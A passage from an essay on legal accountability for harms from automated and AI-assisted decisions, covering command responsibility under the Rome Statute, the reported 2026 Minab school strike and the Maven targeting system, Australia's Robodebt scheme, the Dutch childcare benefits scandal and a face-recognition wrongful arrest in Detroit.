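The judgment remains controversial. The two dissenting judges would have confirmed the conviction. Their opinion ran to 269 pages, compared with 80 for the judgment itself (International Justice Monitor, 2018). Sadat (2019) wrote in *Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* that the judges' separate opinions had caused considerable confusion about the Court's law.

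Suppose complaints about the targeting software lead the commander to order an audit, and the company that built the software audits it only superficially. On the majority's reasoning, the commander could escape conviction by showing that only the company could inspect the model. The two-minute limit would be harder to defend. If the commander could have lengthened it with a single order, the prosecutor could point to the kind of concrete measure the majority demanded.

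### A machine is not a subordinate

Under Article 28, even a commander who took no measures is not guilty unless forces under his or her control committed a crime. A ranking system cannot intend to kill civilians, so its mistakes are not crimes, however many people die. The title of an article by Alessandra Spadaro that Bo cites, "A Weapon is No Subordinate", summarizes the point. To convict the commander, the prosecutor therefore has to show that a human subordinate committed a crime.

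The approver could be that human. Suppose the approver saw washing lines on the screen and realised that families lived in the warehouse, but accepted it anyway to keep up with the list. The approver would have committed a war crime. If there had been complaints that approvers were knowingly accepting occupied buildings, the commander, who had authority over the approver, should have known what was happening and could then be convicted for negligence.

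But an approver who honestly trusted the ranking committed no war crime, so there is no crime for which a negligent commander could be held responsible. So the more completely approvers defer to the machine, the less their superiors risk command responsibility.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that judges should treat AI as a "digital subordinate". The commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to ensure the system had been properly designed and tested, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor the system and be able to stop it. Since punishing software would be useless, discipline would fall on the people behind it. Developers and procurement officers would count as commanders too. They argue that holding all these people to the "should have known" standard would encourage them to be more careful.

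These duties are sensible, but the proposal doesn't create the missing crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent and that the blameworthy parties are human. Their approach would also let a court convict a developer for negligence, but the court would have to prove intent to convict the person who approved the same attack. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defendant would argue that treating software as soldiers does that. States that want this rule would do better to amend the statute than to leave the change to judges.

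### What the commander must have had in mind

A prosecutor who charges the commander with the attack itself does not need to prove that a subordinate is guilty, because authorising the attack was the commander's own act. The obvious charge under the Rome Statute is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, and a person knows of a consequence only if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

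Scharf and Bazzy suggest that the issue is whether relying on faulty AI was a reasonable mistake of fact. Article 32 of the Rome Statute is more lenient, because a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required mental element, even if the mistake was unreasonable. A commander who foolishly but sincerely believed that the warehouse held drone parts did not intend to attack civilians.

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. But a gross failure to verify a target can help prove that the attackers meant to hit civilians or consciously accepted the risk.

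Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means consciously accepting an unjustified risk, is enough to convict a commander. In the 2025 article, Bo reports that war crimes of this kind require direct intent, citing a 2008 decision of the International Criminal Court. Other courts have been less strict, including the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which accepted recklessness when it tried General Stanislav Galić for the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) writes that war crimes must be "willful", which a prosecutor can prove by showing intent or, for some crimes, recklessness. A commander's conviction might therefore depend on which court hears the case.

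The dispute matters especially for AI because people who use targeting software seldom want to kill civilians. They are much more likely to accept a known rate of error, so a court that requires intent will acquit nearly all of them. Bo expects courts to move towards tests based on knowledge and risk. But every attack carries some risk of a mistake, and the laws of war permit attacks that are expected to kill some civilians, provided the number is not excessive. A recklessness test would have to be limited to serious and unjustified risks, or it would make many lawful attacks criminal.

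### Two versions of the warehouse strike

In the first version, staff officers had checked old targets and reported to the commander that one building in ten had changed use since an analyst recorded it, usually because civilians had moved in. The commander read the reports and changed nothing. The approver never saw them and had only a rank and an address.

The approver is not guilty, so the commander is not guilty as a superior. The reports also warned of mistakes by the staff, not crimes. That leaves the attack itself. If errors are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of that morning's twelve targets was civilian is:

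1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

After ten such mornings, or 120 attacks, the chance of having hit at least one civilian building is over 99.99%. The prosecutor could argue that the commander knew the campaign would destroy civilian buildings in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the charge concerns one warehouse, which the commander thought was 90% likely to be a depot. At the International Criminal Court, the defence would probably win. A court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt would probably convict, because the risk was large and a recent photograph could have reduced it.

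Command responsibility requires a guilty subordinate, and for anyone higher up, a guilty commander meets that requirement. A general who had received the same reports and let the attacks continue could therefore be convicted. So could the minister, but only if the reports clearly indicated that the commander was committing crimes.

The engineers are harder to convict. Scharf and Bazzy would extend accessory liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. But under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, someone who aids a crime is liable only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it, and the engineers presumably just wanted to sell a useful product.

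In the second version, nobody had compared old records with the buildings or knew how often the records were wrong. Nobody intended to attack civilians or consciously took an unjustified risk of doing so. The commander may have been negligent, but negligence is not enough for a direct charge, and command responsibility still requires a crime by a subordinate.

| Person | The commander ignored error reports | Nobody knew |
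|---|---|---|
| Approver | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Commander, as a superior | Not guilty, since no subordinate committed a crime | Not guilty, for the same reason |
| Commander, for the attack | Probably guilty if recklessness is enough, probably not if the court requires intent | Not guilty |
| General or minister who received the same reports | Possibly guilty as a superior, if the commander is guilty | Not guilty, since there were no reports |
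| Engineers | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |

The second version is not a responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense, because the engineers and whoever set the two-minute limit may still deserve moral blame for their carelessness. But that carelessness does not amount to a war crime.

Perversely, a commander who never asked how often the records were wrong is safer from conviction than one who did. The "should have known" test is meant to remove that advantage, but it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime.

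### The duty to check the target

A commander can break the laws of war without committing a war crime. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Natali Gbele explains in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that this duty also binds states under customary law, and that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given the information, time and equipment available. Commanders may rely on intelligence from others, but they must assess how reliable it is.

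Gbele argues that commanders must assess a decision-support system as well as the intelligence it has shaped. In the warehouse strike, comparing the ranking with the database would achieve nothing, because the ranking came from the database's two-year-old entry. The approver needed an independent source, such as a new satellite image.

Software can also make more checks feasible. Bo mentions in comments for the Asser Institute that targeting platforms can flag how old their data is and prompt users to verify it again. An army with such a tool can hardly claim that checking the data's age was impracticable. Bo regards failing to configure the system properly and keep its data up to date as itself a breach of the duty.

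Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that if fast, automated targeting becomes normal, lawyers may gradually lower their standards for what is feasible or reasonable. An army could then create its own excuse by giving approvers only two minutes and pointing out that nobody could check more in that time.

That excuse should depend on where the time pressure came from. If an enemy launcher is about to fire, the commander has no choice about the deadline. But the warehouse could not move, and the commander had two minutes only because the army wanted to get through the list. Waiting an hour for a photograph was feasible, even if it would have meant missing the minister's target.

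### Which gaps are new?

Many of these gaps existed long before AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after American officials misidentified the building as a Yugoslav military agency. Their databases did not show where the embassy had moved. A committee advising the prosecutor of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia opposed charging the aircrew or senior leaders, because others had given them the wrong information. The warehouse strike raises much the same problem.

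The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is replying, argues that accountability gaps from autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than the gaps that already exist with human soldiers. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, sincerely believing it is a tank, is not a war criminal either. Bo accepts that the older gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. Calling a death a "mistake" can hide faults that an institution could have corrected. The requirement of intent has nothing to do with AI, as Heller says, so it is a poor reason to ignore the problems AI adds.

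Some obstacles to conviction concern proof. If nobody can reconstruct why a system ranked a building fourth on a list of targets, a prosecutor will struggle to show that anyone could have foreseen the error. The relevant knowledge may also be split between the engineers, who know how their model treats old records, and the army, which knows how often buildings change use. With an autonomous weapon, it can be unclear who carried out the attack. On the other hand, a log showing that the commander opened the error reports would be better evidence than prosecutors usually have.

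*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes a presumption that would shift the burden of evidence to superiors. This has some appeal, since a commander can learn about the system much more easily than the victims' families can. But Article 67 of the Rome Statute bars a court from reversing the burden of proof against the accused, and the judges who acquitted Bemba held that commanders need not prove their measures sufficient. Cho's presumption would probably be easier to defend in a claim for compensation, where nobody risks prison.

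### What remains when nobody is guilty

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime, if that conduct breaches an international obligation. In the second version of the strike it probably did, because the forces bombed a building based on a two-year-old record without checking again. The state would then owe reparation. The main difficulty is getting it to pay, because the families have no individual right to a remedy under international law and would usually depend on their own government to bring a claim.

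State responsibility also has a limit. Suppose again that the army checked everything carefully and the families had moved in the night before. There may have been no breach, and without a breach the state owes nothing. Crootof (2026) thinks the high standards for war crimes and state responsibility are appropriate, but points out in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that together they leave a loophole for accidents.

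Military discipline can punish carelessness that criminal law cannot. An army can reprimand, demote or dismiss an officer for neglecting a duty without proving any intention to kill civilians. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing at least 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. But discipline depends on the army's willingness to judge its own people, and it gives the victims nothing.

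*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes making states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict, whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. (A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation.) War crimes trials would continue alongside these claims, much as a driver can face both a prosecution and a lawsuit. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, and states would have a financial reason to avoid accidents.

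Governments already compensate some victims of war. *Collateral Damages* describes how the US military paid civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan through the Foreign Claims Act and condolence payments. States also set up special bodies for particular wars, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, but *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) notes that these tend to serve politically popular groups of victims. Under a permanent system, compensation would not depend on who the victims were.

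Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that requiring payment without fault is likely to disrupt the balance of interests in the laws of war. For instance, an army might come to treat payment as the price of a careless strike. That risk seems real if the national treasury pays, because the officer who set the two-minute limit would never notice the cost. The risk would be smaller if the money came from the budget of the command that carried out the strike.

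Compensation claims could also help prosecutors in cases over later strikes. If the ministry had already paid for ten buildings wrongly bombed because of old records, and had told its commanders why, a commander who kept using those records unchecked could no longer claim that nobody knew about the problem.

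## Who has answered for the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. An American database still listed the building as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. As far as public reporting shows, by late November 2026 the US Department of Defense had not published its findings, accepted responsibility or disciplined anyone.

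### The morning and the dead

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reconstructs the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff phoned parents to come and fetch their children. One father collected his son, but two younger relatives stayed to wait for their own father. About ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

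It is still unclear how many missiles hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three on the whole compound. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, counts at least two on the school and a pharmacy beside it. There is less doubt about whose missiles they were. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, identified an American Tomahawk from video and satellite images, according to the Asser Institute, and Iran has no Tomahawks.

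The best casualty figures come from Airwars, which identified 157 of the dead by name. They included 123 children, none older than 13. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168, with 95 to 111 people injured. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and Iranian authorities told The New York Times there were at least 175, according to Human Rights Watch. The lower figures seem more reliable, because Airwars worked from names and an Iranian prosecutor had no obvious reason to undercount.

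### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base next door. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the military's unpublished review. Satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Outsiders can check all of this, but almost everything known about what happened inside the American military comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

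According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military's main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a different tool, not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its listing. An American official gave the Associated Press a similar account of the analyst's discovery. The two reports may rest on the same sources, so they may not be independent confirmation.

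Old satellite images are only part of the explanation. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, after the walls and the playground appeared. If these reports are right, the military had pictures of a school, and either nobody looked at them closely or nobody recognised what they showed.

Staff had later chances to catch the mistake. American doctrine provides for optional "target vetting", which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign, began the process for Minab. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that human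 reviewers would also have looked at targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They would normally send anything odd for a computerised comparison of old and new images, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to find the school odd.

Torpey reports that the teams specialising in protecting civilians had shrunk by roughly 90% across the department, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the launch. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He also said that people there already knew the lists were out of date, so the cuts made an existing problem worse.

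### What the Maven Smart System did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one program. Staff can plan strikes in it by clicking and dragging, which Albergotti says cuts hours or days of work to minutes. It can also suggest targets and help staff rank them, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

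With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. It was a fixed site, and former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound had probably been on a target list the United States built up over decades. Maven therefore probably did not discover it. According to Torpey, the site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

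Some early reports said that Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some people at Centcom relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag stale records or contradictory intelligence, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies," and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data's quality.

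Both accounts can be true, in which case some staff thought the software was checking the age of the records while the company thought the government was. A contract can settle who is liable for bad data, but it does not protect anyone if the people using the software do not know what it leaves unchecked. Someone at Centcom should have made sure they knew, and public reports do not show whose job that was.

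After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies. The additions suggest that the military could have asked for such a check before the war, but they do not show that Palantir failed to deliver what it had promised.

### How the explanation changed

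In March, after footage of a Tomahawk missile had appeared, President Donald Trump said that the strike "was done by Iran", Crust News reports. By June he was saying "Mistakes are made" and "Nobody did that on purpose". At about the same time, he said "I don't think it was us", according to the Associated Press. In a later Fox News interview, he said he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

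Many critics of the war suspected AI from the start. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Hegseth to ask what part Maven and other AI tools had played. On 11 March, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), The New York Times reported the military's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike and had used outdated data. Officers at Centcom had reportedly created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Middle East Eye. Also on 11 March, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that American forces were using advanced AI tools to process data for the campaign, according to Amnesty International.

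A week later, Albergotti reported that humans were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. In September, officials involved in the military's review told Bloomberg about three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on Maven.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources mostly explained why the listing was wrong, while Bloomberg's also explained why nobody caught it. But both groups may have had reasons to favour one explanation. Officers might prefer to blame a product for a check they failed to make, and supporters of military AI might prefer to blame the analysts. The unpublished report could show how much weight the investigators gave each failure.

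### Nearly nine months of waiting for a report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Torpey's summary. Officials have not admitted this publicly, but they have come close. They said that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base, according to Airwars. After The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran, Cooper denied American involvement in all 39 cases except Minab, according to another Airwars record (2026).

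In 2021 the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility for a missile strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. The Minab investigation has been much slower. Centcom commissioned it and was reviewing the findings by the summer, even though its own officers had reportedly set the strike's coordinates. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. Crust News says nobody had ordered that review, and quotes an official who told CNN that Centcom "locked down the investigation".

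On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, though it had been almost finished for months. The report does not seem to have been released in the three weeks after the vote. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, were still examining American accountability in mid-November.

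Members of Congress have tried to force the release of the report. In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the department submitted it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). More demands followed in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that mentions the strike. The complaints come from both parties. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, said that Congress had not received enough information.

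### Was it a crime?

A United Nations fact-finding mission said in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack on a clearly identifiable civilian building. It found that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

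The mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. American officials quoted in the press described a fixed site with an outdated database listing. Both accounts could be true, but if planners were pursuing a commander, they had a reason to look at the site shortly before the attack, and the outdated listing would be a much weaker excuse.

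On the reported facts, the United States probably breached its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. It chose when to start the war, the building could not move, and an internet search would have found the school. An editor's introduction to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, raises the question of why Iran would put a school next to a military facility. Iran should answer that, but the school's location does not excuse the failure to verify. The reported preliminary finding is that the Americans targeted the school building itself, rather than hitting it with a stray missile meant for the base.

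Convicting an individual would be much harder. The mission attributes awareness of the risk to the United States, but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware of it. According to the officials, the analyst who knew about the changes did not plan the strike, and the planners did not know about the school. If the person who approved the strike sincerely believed the listing, command responsibility would fail too, as it did for the warehouse.

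A prosecutor would have a better case against a senior officer who knew that the records were unreliable and ordered no new checks. Such knowledge may have been fairly common. According to The Decoder, American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the database system in 2020. A court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt might convict such an officer, but no public information identifies one. The government could compensate the families even if no one is convicted, and Crootof's proposal would require it to.

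### Which failures came from AI?

| Failure | Evidence | Would it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The database listed the school as military | Unnamed officials, in several news reports | Yes |
| The 2019 note never reached the planners | Unnamed officials | Yes |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Bloomberg's report, with a former official confirming the cuts | Probably |
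| Staff may not have vetted the target | Unknown | Unknown |
| The pace left less time for further checks | Unnamed officials | Perhaps, but Maven made the pace easier to reach |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale records | Unnamed officials | No |

AI did not create the wrong listing, and a wrong listing can be enough to cause a disaster. American officials made much the same mistake without AI, which led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. At Minab, AI probably mattered later, when staff who trusted Maven may have skipped a check they would otherwise have made. It is hard to know whether that check would have saved the school, because people had already reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

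Maven's effect on the pace of planning may have been more important. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and Maven let staff prepare one quickly. Without Maven, the military would have needed many more people or a shorter target list, and either might have given someone more time to examine the school. But the school could easily have been on a shorter list too, since the database recorded it as part of a military site near the Strait of Hormuz.

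Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than analysts can. That is plausible in this case, since an automated comparison with Google Maps might well have flagged the school for human review. But more AI may not make a whole campaign safer. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If better checks halved the rate of mistakes but the military attacked three times as many targets, it would hit 50% more civilian buildings.

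## Who has answered when automated systems wronged people in welfare and policing?

The families in Minab depend on a foreign military to investigate itself. People wronged by their own government can appeal to a tribunal, sue, complain to an ombudsman or vote ministers out. Officials should therefore be most likely to answer for automated decisions in a welfare agency or a city police force.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

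From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income. It demanded repayment from those who couldn't.

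Robodebt was simple automation, not AI. Its software did not learn from data, and a clerk could have done the same sums with a calculator. The case therefore shows how delegation can affect responsibility even without AI.

Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for half a financial year and then claimed a student benefit for the other half. Suppose a student like Amato earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from January to June. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 in a fortnight. (These amounts are invented.) The student truthfully reports earning nothing from January onwards, but the software calculates:

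- Average income: 13 × $2,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Benefit apparently due: $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $400) = $200 a fortnight
- Apparent overpayment: 13 × ($500 − $200) = $3,900

The student owes nothing. The sum would be right only for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, and hardly anyone on benefits did. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford reports in Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, less than 3% of those on youth payments and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments had a stable income over the year.

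Compliance officers had previously done parts of this work by hand, according to a 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Under the new process, the software filled gaps in a person's records with averaged income. The person accused of owing money became the main safeguard, and because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, some people had to find payslips at least five years old.

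In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, wrote that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Many documented deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

### Who could have stopped Robodebt

Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that said the scheme would need new legislation, and he agreed that the departments should work on it. By early March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal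 on 25 March.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission traces part of this reversal to Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services. He told officers at Social Services that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it.

Other people could have ended the scheme later. A tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions repeatedly rejected averaging as grounds for a debt, but the government kept using it. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the investigators. The Ombudsman then concluded that the scheme was lawful. Averaging stopped only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke social security law.

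Robodebt had the problem of many hands, but the decisive warnings were in writing, and investigators could later establish who had received them. Nothing technical prevented anyone from understanding the calculation. Gordon de Brouwer, head of the Australian Public Service Commission, says front-line staff and junior officers raised concerns properly and were not listened to.

### What happened to the ministers and officials

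The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, blamed ministers as well as officials. It found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" (quoted in Beach). It said he should have asked why the warning that the plan needed legislation had disappeared, since he had read it only weeks earlier and knew the plan still involved averaging. The inquiry also found that Alan Tudge, who became minister for human services in 2016, had abused his power by using benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

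In a sealed chapter, the inquiry referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission at first decided not to act. It reopened the matter after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four.

The two inquiries disagree about more than whether Morrison was dishonest. The anti-corruption commission did not even accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. It was one of 51 in his department's budget submission, and ministers have to rely on officials who certify that a proposal is lawful. That is a fair account of how Cabinet works, but Morrison had a specific reason to ask about this proposal, because he had signed the earlier briefing. If a heavy workload excuses a minister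 from following up a written warning, ministers will become less accountable as their workload grows.

The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors either. It can compel witnesses to answer, but key admissions Withnell and Wilson made to it cannot be used against them in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak. The public got a fuller explanation but no trial, which shows how learning from an error can conflict with punishing it.

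Proving what officials knew was difficult throughout. The judge who approved a first settlement in 2021 thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that it was "quite another thing" to prove they knew the scheme was unlawful. The same distinction between what people should have known and what they can be proved to have known benefits a commander who never asks how old the target records are.

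Discipline required less proof but could be used against fewer people. In September 2024 the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times in total. It named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had both headed the Department of Human Services. Campbell had failed to ensure the department got legal advice in 2017, and had allowed a culture in which staff could not properly raise problems. Leon had told the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain", and was slow to seek the Solicitor-General's advice.

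Leon was found to have breached the code 13 times through four failings, and Campbell 12 times through six. These totals are a poor guide to blame because one failing can breach several parts of the code. Leon told the news agency AAP that she stood by her efforts to get definitive legal advice and end the scheme.

The Australian Public Service Commission could not punish either of them, because it has no power over people who have left. Its *Inquiry outcomes* lists the penalties recommended for those who had stayed: two demotions, one pay cut, three fines and five reprimands, with some people receiving more than one. Several of those who had left might have faced dismissal. An official who expected to be dismissed therefore had a good reason to resign early. The Royal Commission had recommended allowing disciplinary declarations against former officials, which would at least put their conduct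 on record.

The state paid much more than any individual did. A first settlement in 2021 was worth about A$112 million. In June 2026 Beach approved another worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. The New Daily (2026) puts registered claimants at about 125,000 and the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation, the compensation averages about A$3,500 per claimant. Claimants can ask for an individual assessment or take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on whether the government took money they did not owe. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, expects the assessed payments to begin only in mid-2028.

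The new settlement covers a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Beach thought the government would clearly have been liable for any official who met that test. But because the parties settled, no court decided whether anyone did. No minister or official has been prosecuted.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

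The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 to 2019 it used a model that learned from past cases to score how likely an application was to contain errors or fraud. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the system gave these officials no explanation for a high score. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

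The model was only one cause of the scandal. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and officials interpreted the law as requiring all-or-nothing repayment. A parent who could not prove they had paid their own small contribution might have to return the entire year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or pursued them far too harshly, and some lost their homes.

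The reviewing officials could have rejected the model's fraud flags, but they weren't shown the reasons for them and so had little basis for disagreeing. Others had better information. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had treated one large group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. Members of parliament had demanded a hard line on fraud, and the country's highest administrative court rejected the all-or-nothing rule only in 2019, though it could have done so years earlier.

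A Dutch parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, but this was weaker accountability than it sounds, because an election was due two months later anyway. Prime minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker, his party won the most seats, and he led the next cabinet. A few politicians faced more personal consequences, including Menno Snel, the junior minister for benefits, who had resigned in 2019, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister who gave up the Labour Party leadership.

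No court held an individual official criminally liable. The finance ministry reported the tax authority to prosecutors over possible discrimination and extortion, but in January 2021 they declined to open a criminal investigation because they saw too little reason to suspect individual officials and the state was immune. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality and €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist, though these fines only moved public money from one part of the state to another. The government also promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, far more than most Robodebt claimants will get.

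### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police used face-recognition software to compare a poor-quality still from the shop's video with a database of photographs. An examiner picked out an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived nearby and had not been in the shop. According to records from his later lawsuit, the photo ranked only ninth among the candidates. The examiner's report carried a warning that the match was a lead for investigators and not sufficient grounds for an arrest.

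A Detroit detective put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to the shop's security contractor, who had seen the thief only in the same video. She chose Williams, and the detective got a warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his house in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When he held the still next to his face during questioning, the officers could see that he was not the man in it.

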